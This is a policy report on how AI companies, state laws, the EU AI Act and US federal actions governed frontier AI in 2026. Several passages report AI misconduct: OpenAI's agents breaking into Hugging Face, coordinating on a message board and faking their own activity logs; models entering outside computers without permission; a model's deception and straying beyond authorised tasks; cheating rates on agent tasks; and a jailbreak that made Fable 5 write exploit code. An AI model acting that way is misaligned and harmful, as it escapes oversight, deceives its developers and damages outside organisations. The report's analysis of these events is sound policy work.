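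In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends staying at the front by arguing that a leading company can show that careful practices are possible, and that rivals then copy them to avoid losing staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is one executive's recollection, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits can see, such as publishing a risk report. Recruits can hardly tell whether a company spent a week or six months on the tests behind that report.

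The company may have dropped the promise because keeping it had become too expensive, because it would have done little good, or both. Either reason would have led to the same behaviour, and the company's own account is not enough to determine which mattered more. The case does show that a company can drop a voluntary commitment before it has to act on it.

### Costs that companies accepted anyway

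Companies have also held models back at their own expense. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws, and withheld the model from public release.

OpenAI did something comparable in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes this explanation to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the tests had found more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost about a month, plus whatever it had spent on the shelved model.

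A simple race model would not predict this delay, since rivals kept releasing models. But the decision only partly tests whether a company will protect strangers at its own expense. Customers also do not want a model that deceives them, and the Hugging Face break-in had happened only two months earlier. Another scandal might have hurt the company more than a month's delay did.

Rivals under similar pressure also behave quite differently. The security company Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated on the task. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) gave these results in December:

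| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The cheating rates are further apart than they would be if competition forced every company down to the same level of care, so companies have room to choose. But the gap between Google's two models is wider than the gap between OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's, which suggests that much depends on the particular model and not only on the company's attitude. Because paying customers will notice cheating, the rates show little about how each company handles dangers that its customers never see.

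The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had reviewers grade companies in six areas for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic came first overall and in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI led. Between editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI (now SpaceXAI) fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. Both xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments. The grades reward published frameworks and transparency, so they only partly measure how safe a company's models are.

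None of this shows what companies would do if governments left them alone. News of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision came on September 28, 2026, the day before six companies signed the White House Accord and after months of US officials intervening in releases. A company in that position may hold back a model because it cares about the risk, fears a worse product, or wants to show that no law is needed, and its announcement would be the same in each case.

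The threat of regulation may make companies look either more or less careful than they would be without it. A company that expects a rule may put off safety work until it knows what will count as compliance, or rush to release a model before the rule takes effect. Earlier years are little help in showing how companies would act without the threat. Companies faced less of it in 2020, but their models were too weak for safeguards against catastrophe to matter, and they had far less revenue to lose.

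### Who pays for safety

If buyers paid enough for safety, AI companies would provide it without promises or laws. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), published by CNAS, a Washington research organisation that works on national security, predicts that buyers' willingness to pay for safety will vary by customer. The paper draws on dozens of confidential interviews with AI companies, their business customers, investors and officials.

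- Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk, so they will probably ask for more safety and security.
- Consumers know less about what they are buying, and some of the harm may fall on other people.
- When a developer uses its models only inside the company, no customer is there to ask for anything, and governments find the risks hard to see.

The last group may be the most important for severe risks, since developers increasingly use AI to build AI. CNAS does not measure how much more any of these customers will pay. A business that asks for safety also may not be asking for the kind that protects the public. For example, a bank wants a model that does not leak its records, but it has no special reason to pay for one that refuses to help criminals harm other people.

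Governments can also want fewer limits on how AI is used. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists that dispute among the risks Anthropic disclosed to investors.

Anthropic's share offering was an unusually direct test of investors' attitudes. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its section on risks was 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's when Meta went public, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) adds that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests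 against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that this duty might lead some investors to value the shares less.

Investors bought the shares anyway, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day. This does not prove that they value safety, because they may have valued the revenue. It also doesn't show that they ignored the duty, because there is no otherwise identical company without one to compare prices with. The warning about extinction would hardly affect the price, because an investor who sold the shares to avoid that risk would still lose every other investment if extinction happened.

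New shareholders have little power to make Anthropic more or less careful. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and an independent trust elects a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Investors could still put pressure on Anthropic by refusing to provide more money, which it will probably need because it has $800 billion of commitments.

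Insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure. The Financial Times' *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (2025) reported that several large US insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A refusal to insure gives a company some warning that its product is dangerous, but it doesn't offer the company a lower premium for taking more care. The premiums in Trout's proposal, which would reward careful developers, do not yet exist for catastrophes.

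### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Many people inside the companies say they would like to slow down together. More than 1,100 people signed a statement in 2026 arguing that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down on its own, according to The AI Daily Brief. The signers, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, asked the US government to support the international development of tools to control the pace of AI.

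In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and the evaluators have since begun work. This step makes a company easier to check but does not slow it down. Amodei left slowing development to the later steps and called some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

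Antitrust law is the legal obstacle to a joint pause by AI companies. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, because competitors who sell less can charge more. A joint pause has a similar form, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

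Felstead applies this to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves.

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
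| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who orders pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still limits another's output | Stronger |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other | High, because a court may treat it as a plain limit on output | Strongest, if they can verify it |

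Commitment, notice to rivals, verification and penalties for cheating would all help a pause hold, but in an antitrust case they would also be the plaintiff's best evidence that the companies had an agreement. Antitrust law therefore makes it risky for companies to set up the quick mutual checks that pacing depends on in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a professional association argued that competitive bidding would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient when the risks are catastrophic and fall on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and treble damages: a company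 that cost its customers $1 billion would owe them $3 billion.

Four consumers brought such a case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, on September 18, 2026, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not wait for one, and the next day Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the antitrust risk.

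The plaintiffs may well lose, since talking about safety is not the same as agreeing to slow down. But the case penalises openness, because the plaintiffs would have had nothing to quote from a company that coordinated in secret.

Less ambitious cooperation is easier to defend. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes companies testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and sharing safety methods and incident reports. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer in private practice, also thinks that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. These activities can improve safety work, but they do not change the reward for speed.

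AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration suspects the companies of trying to protect their position, as indicated by the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from a different political direction, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

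The suspicion is reasonable because a few dominant companies that agreed to develop more slowly could save money on research and keep charging the same prices. An exemption would not require them to spend the savings on safety. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Many preferred guidance from the agencies, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. Such a letter would reassure companies about federal enforcement but would not stop state attorneys general or consumers like the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing.

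Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when a model passes a defined danger threshold. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The government would also decide when a pause began and ended, so companies would find it harder to use one to protect their profits. In a November essay, Amodei also asks for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

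## What binding laws in US states and the European Union have changed

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. These are mainly disclosure laws, which require a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. None of them requires a company to stop when its model reaches a set level of danger. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks, but leaves much of the method up to them.

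| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | All providers on the EU market; extra duties for severe risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
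| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general | European Commission |
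| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

### One template in three states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

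A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and no minimum testing period. With each new model, the developer publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It also sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

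The main legal change is that SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so breaking a promise in it is now a violation. Before the law, OpenAI faced no penalty when it failed to give its safety team the computing power it had promised. But a developer can still change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and postponed enforcement to January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

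New York's amended law copies most of SB 53 but creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. It also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has paid its share of the office's costs and filed a statement about its ownership and contacts (New York State Senate, 2026). This looks a little like licensing, but the office does not judge whether the model is safe, and the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day plus the unpaid costs.

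Illinois added a yearly outside audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. The audit requirement begins in 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, also delayed the framework duty until 2028.

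The Illinois text forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch to another the next year. In Gujarat, auditors under a similar arrangement reported far too many plants as clean. The Illinois audit also checks mainly whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company that faithfully carried out a weak plan could pass an honest audit.

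Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026). A framework published on a website is visible everywhere, so one document can serve all three. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a common state-level model is emerging, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

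### The European rules

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, help businesses that build on their models understand them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

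Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the ability to cause large-scale harm across the EU, have further duties. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Unlike SB 53, the Act therefore requires a company to reduce risk even if it has committed to little in its own framework.

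A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, the signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories define their own danger levels and acceptance criteria, but the AI Office can ask them to justify these.

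Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Its power to impose fines began on August 2, 2026, a year after the companies' duties took effect. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

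In Europe, companies disclose mainly to regulators, whereas SB 53 requires them to report to the public (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Reports to regulators can include details that would help criminals or rivals if published, but keeping those details confidential makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the company or the regulator is doing its job.

### What companies already did

In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient. Sixteen companies had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit more than a year before the law passed. Counting the frameworks online today would therefore greatly exaggerate what the laws achieved.

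| Practice | Before the laws | What the laws added |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Common among leading developers | A list of subjects, and a penalty for not publishing |
| Following the framework | Voluntary | A fine for breaking it |
| Changing the framework | At the company's discretion | A public justification within 30 days |
| Reporting on a new model | Common, in documents called system cards | Required contents, though a system card can still contain them |
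| Reporting on internal use | Rare and voluntary | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Outside evaluation | By invitation | A yearly compliance audit in Illinois from 2028 |

In response to SB 53, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later, it dropped the commitment to pause from the voluntary policy. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces, and it can remove promises from that document by revising it.

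KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute's safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain danger levels. The institute grades companies against its own view of good practice, not against SB 53, so a poor grade does not mean that a company broke the law. But the finding shows that a duty to publish promises did not stop companies from weakening them.

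The direct cost of these laws is probably small for the largest companies. If compliance cost $5 million a year, an illustrative figure, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and less than 0.01 percent for Anthropic, whose revenue is currently running at about $67 billion a year. Companies would also do much of the testing and writing without the laws. The EU's mitigation duties could cost far more, because a company may have to add safeguards or delay a release to meet them.

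The public cannot yet see how many incidents companies have reported. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, and California's first anonymised yearly summary is due from January 2027. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Even then, a low number of reports could mean that models are safe, that companies fail to report, or that the definition of an incident is too narrow.

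### The Hugging Face test

The definition is narrow, as events in the summer of 2026 showed. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, around 1,200 AI agents had found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their own activity logs. But at a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

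SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident". One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack was none of these three, because it physically injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

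The fourth is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the exception as covering the test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking, and faking logs to mislead the developer is arguably a different behaviour. A court could read the provision more broadly than the state did, although a prosecutor would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

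California legislators narrowed the law before passing it. Amendments listed in a State Assembly analysis limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made assessments of internal models confidential. New York and Illinois shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours but copied the four definitions almost word for word, so their deadlines would not have started running either. New York's new office can consider additional reporting rules, which may close part of the gap.

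The EU code looks broader here. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is less certain that the rule applies to an attack from inside a laboratory. OpenAI said that both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model took part.

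Because the companies had no legal duty to report, the public depended on what they chose to reveal. OpenAI disclosed the attack itself and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. It restricted them to activity during the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed other cases of their systems entering outside organisations' computers without permission, and SB 53 did not cover those either.

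OpenAI responded by asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request suggests that the incident changed the politics of the law. The company's other safety measures that summer are poor evidence of the law's effect, because OpenAI had strong reasons to improve its security after attacking another company, even without SB 53.

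### Enforcement so far

An early public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. A watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The group argued that even if the framework's rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. A framework that a company writes for itself can be hard to enforce, because vague wording gives the company a defence.

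California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the suit calls the company a public nuisance and its safety claims deceptive.

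SB 53 leaves a company's duties under other laws intact, so the state can still pursue an incident that fell outside the reporting rule. If California wins, the much older law of public nuisance may have more force against a developer than SB 53, which was written to regulate AI developers. The published promises could still help, because a court can compare them with what the company did.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, which had taken effect more than seven months earlier. Because the incident reports were secret and no auditor was required, even legislators had little information about compliance.

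### The fine against a month's delay

Suppose a company skips an extra month of testing that its framework requires. Under the deterrence condition, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed what the company gains by skipping the testing. By the rough estimate given earlier, a month's delay in growth would cost Anthropic about $2.8 billion in revenue over the next quarter. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so even if the state caught every offender, it would need to prove about 2,800 separate violations to match the lost revenue.

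Lost revenue overstates the company's gain from breaking the law, because serving fewer customers also costs less. The next table therefore shows the chance of detection needed to deter a company that gains the whole $2.8 billion, half of it, or a tenth. A tenth is close to Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter.

| Maximum fine | Gain of $2.8 billion | Gain of $1.4 billion | Gain of $0.28 billion |
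|---|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| EU, turnover of $67 billion: $2 billion | Cannot deter | 69% | 14% |
| EU, turnover of $22 billion: $0.67 billion | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 42% |
| EU, turnover of $400 billion: $12 billion | 23% | 12% | 2% |

The EU bases its fine on turnover in the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. The third row shows the effect if last year's turnover was a third of the current annual rate. The last row represents a company that earns most of its money from other businesses. The same breach could therefore cost a large conglomerate many times more than a young AI company with an equally dangerous model. The figures are maximum fines, and regulators rarely start at the maximum.

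Restoring the American fines to their original levels would make little difference, because Anthropic earns $10 million in about 80 minutes. A fine proportional to turnover grows with the company, but the Commission's power to remove a model from the European market is probably the stronger deterrent.

The calculation is less damaging to SB 53 as a disclosure law. Publishing a report does not take a month, and a $1 million fine plus the embarrassment may well exceed the cost of writing one. But the fine fails when a company's own promise becomes expensive to keep, because the company can either break the promise and risk a fine it will barely notice, or revise the promise and pay nothing.

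### Whether disclosure is worth having

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* for laws like SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own precautions, then gives public bodies some means to check the results. Better evidence can support stricter rules later and reduce the risk of writing a bad standard into law now. One author has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, but the argument depends on these checks rather than on trust in either company. For the checks to work, they say, California still needs stronger evaluation and more complete information on serious incidents.

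Disclosure rules are also quick to introduce. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal plan from OpenAI that builds on the state laws, and finds that its transparency rules are the most ready to implement because templates already exist. There is no agreed method yet for testing for risks such as loss of control. Brookings sees SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into rules the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

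Critics mainly object that the laws set no level of safety. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt any safety plan it likes and be honest about it. Khan makes a related criticism of OpenAI's plan, under which the developer would write the framework and the report and decide what to redact. An audit of compliance would not reveal whether the report left out something important. Khan suggests specifying what the report must contain, giving the regulator an unredacted copy and having someone settle disputes over redactions.

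Penalties for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less. A company that promises six months of testing and stops after five breaks the law, while one that promises one month and completes it does not, even though the first company's model may well be safer. Companies must explain in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so if the whole industry tests too little, the law may help make that the norm. A minimum standard would prevent this, but someone would have to know where to set it.

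California's experience so far suggests that disclosure rules provide evidence about companies more than they restrain them. Outsiders now have written promises to hold companies to, but the most revealing facts about the Hugging Face attack came from voluntary disclosure. On December 7, 2026, state legislators introduced two stronger bills. AB 1 would build on SB 53, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes SB 27 as far more aggressive. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that developers use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in that research. In Gan's model, that combination works much better than a spending minimum alone.

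## How the US government held back AI releases in 2026

None of the state disclosure laws lets an official keep a dangerous model off the market. In June 2026 the federal government restricted the release of AI models twice within two weeks, without any new law. It made Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using, and it got OpenAI to limit the launch of a third. The Trump administration had taken office opposing AI regulation. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described its approach as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

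### The June 2 executive order

Anthropic's announcement in April of how well its Mythos model could find unknown software flaws led to the interventions. On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the government tests models for hacking ability on a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

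Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and officials could choose those partners together. Because the public launch would come after this limited release, officials might have a model for well over a month before the public does. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

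An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a compulsory system this way, because he would have needed authority from an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warns that voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in another area, such as biology, could fall outside the framework.

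### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in any country. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

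Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later learned, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards through prompting. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

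Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It argued that recalling models for such narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government did not publicise the order or its reasons, as Just Security pointed out, so outsiders had no official account to compare with Anthropic's.

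### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce relied on export-control law, which lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

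Lawyers questioned several steps in this reasoning, starting with the idea that the law controls models. An earlier rule, which the administration had already abandoned, would have covered model weights, but Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter named no such item.

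The larger doubt is whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, explains that a company can "export" technology without sending it abroad, by releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. But a Fable user types a question and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.

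Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because engineers can also, with difficulty, recover a finished program's source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

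The military-intelligence rule also fit poorly, because it covers particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreign national. Mayer Brown acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for seeing a risk, but it found no precedent for requiring licences worldwide on those grounds.

Other parts of government had little chance to object beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026). On June 18, House members sent Commerce questions about what they called "a significant new application" of these powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce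 had exceeded its authority. By then the models had been off for 11 days, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A government can therefore get what it wants under a doubtful legal theory before a judge rules on it.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Commerce eased the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and Anthropic restored access for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable's customers regained access the next day, almost 19 days after losing it. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce based the decision on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back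 if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also makes Fable refuse more harmless coding requests. The company promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. Some of this extended earlier cooperation, but Anthropic agreed to this safety investment while the government was holding back its best products.

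The withdrawal put much more financial pressure on Anthropic than any state fine could. The company's third-quarter revenue implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or roughly $2.4 billion in 19 days. If, for illustration, the withdrawal cost a tenth of that 19-day revenue, the loss would be $240 million, or 240 times California's maximum fine for a violation.

But this was not a common rule. The order applied to one company, and customers who lost Fable could switch to a rival's model.

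### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners that day and told officials who they were. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, reported that OpenAI let the administration screen the model's users. Altman called the change "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI accepted the limits as the best route to a wider release, but did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

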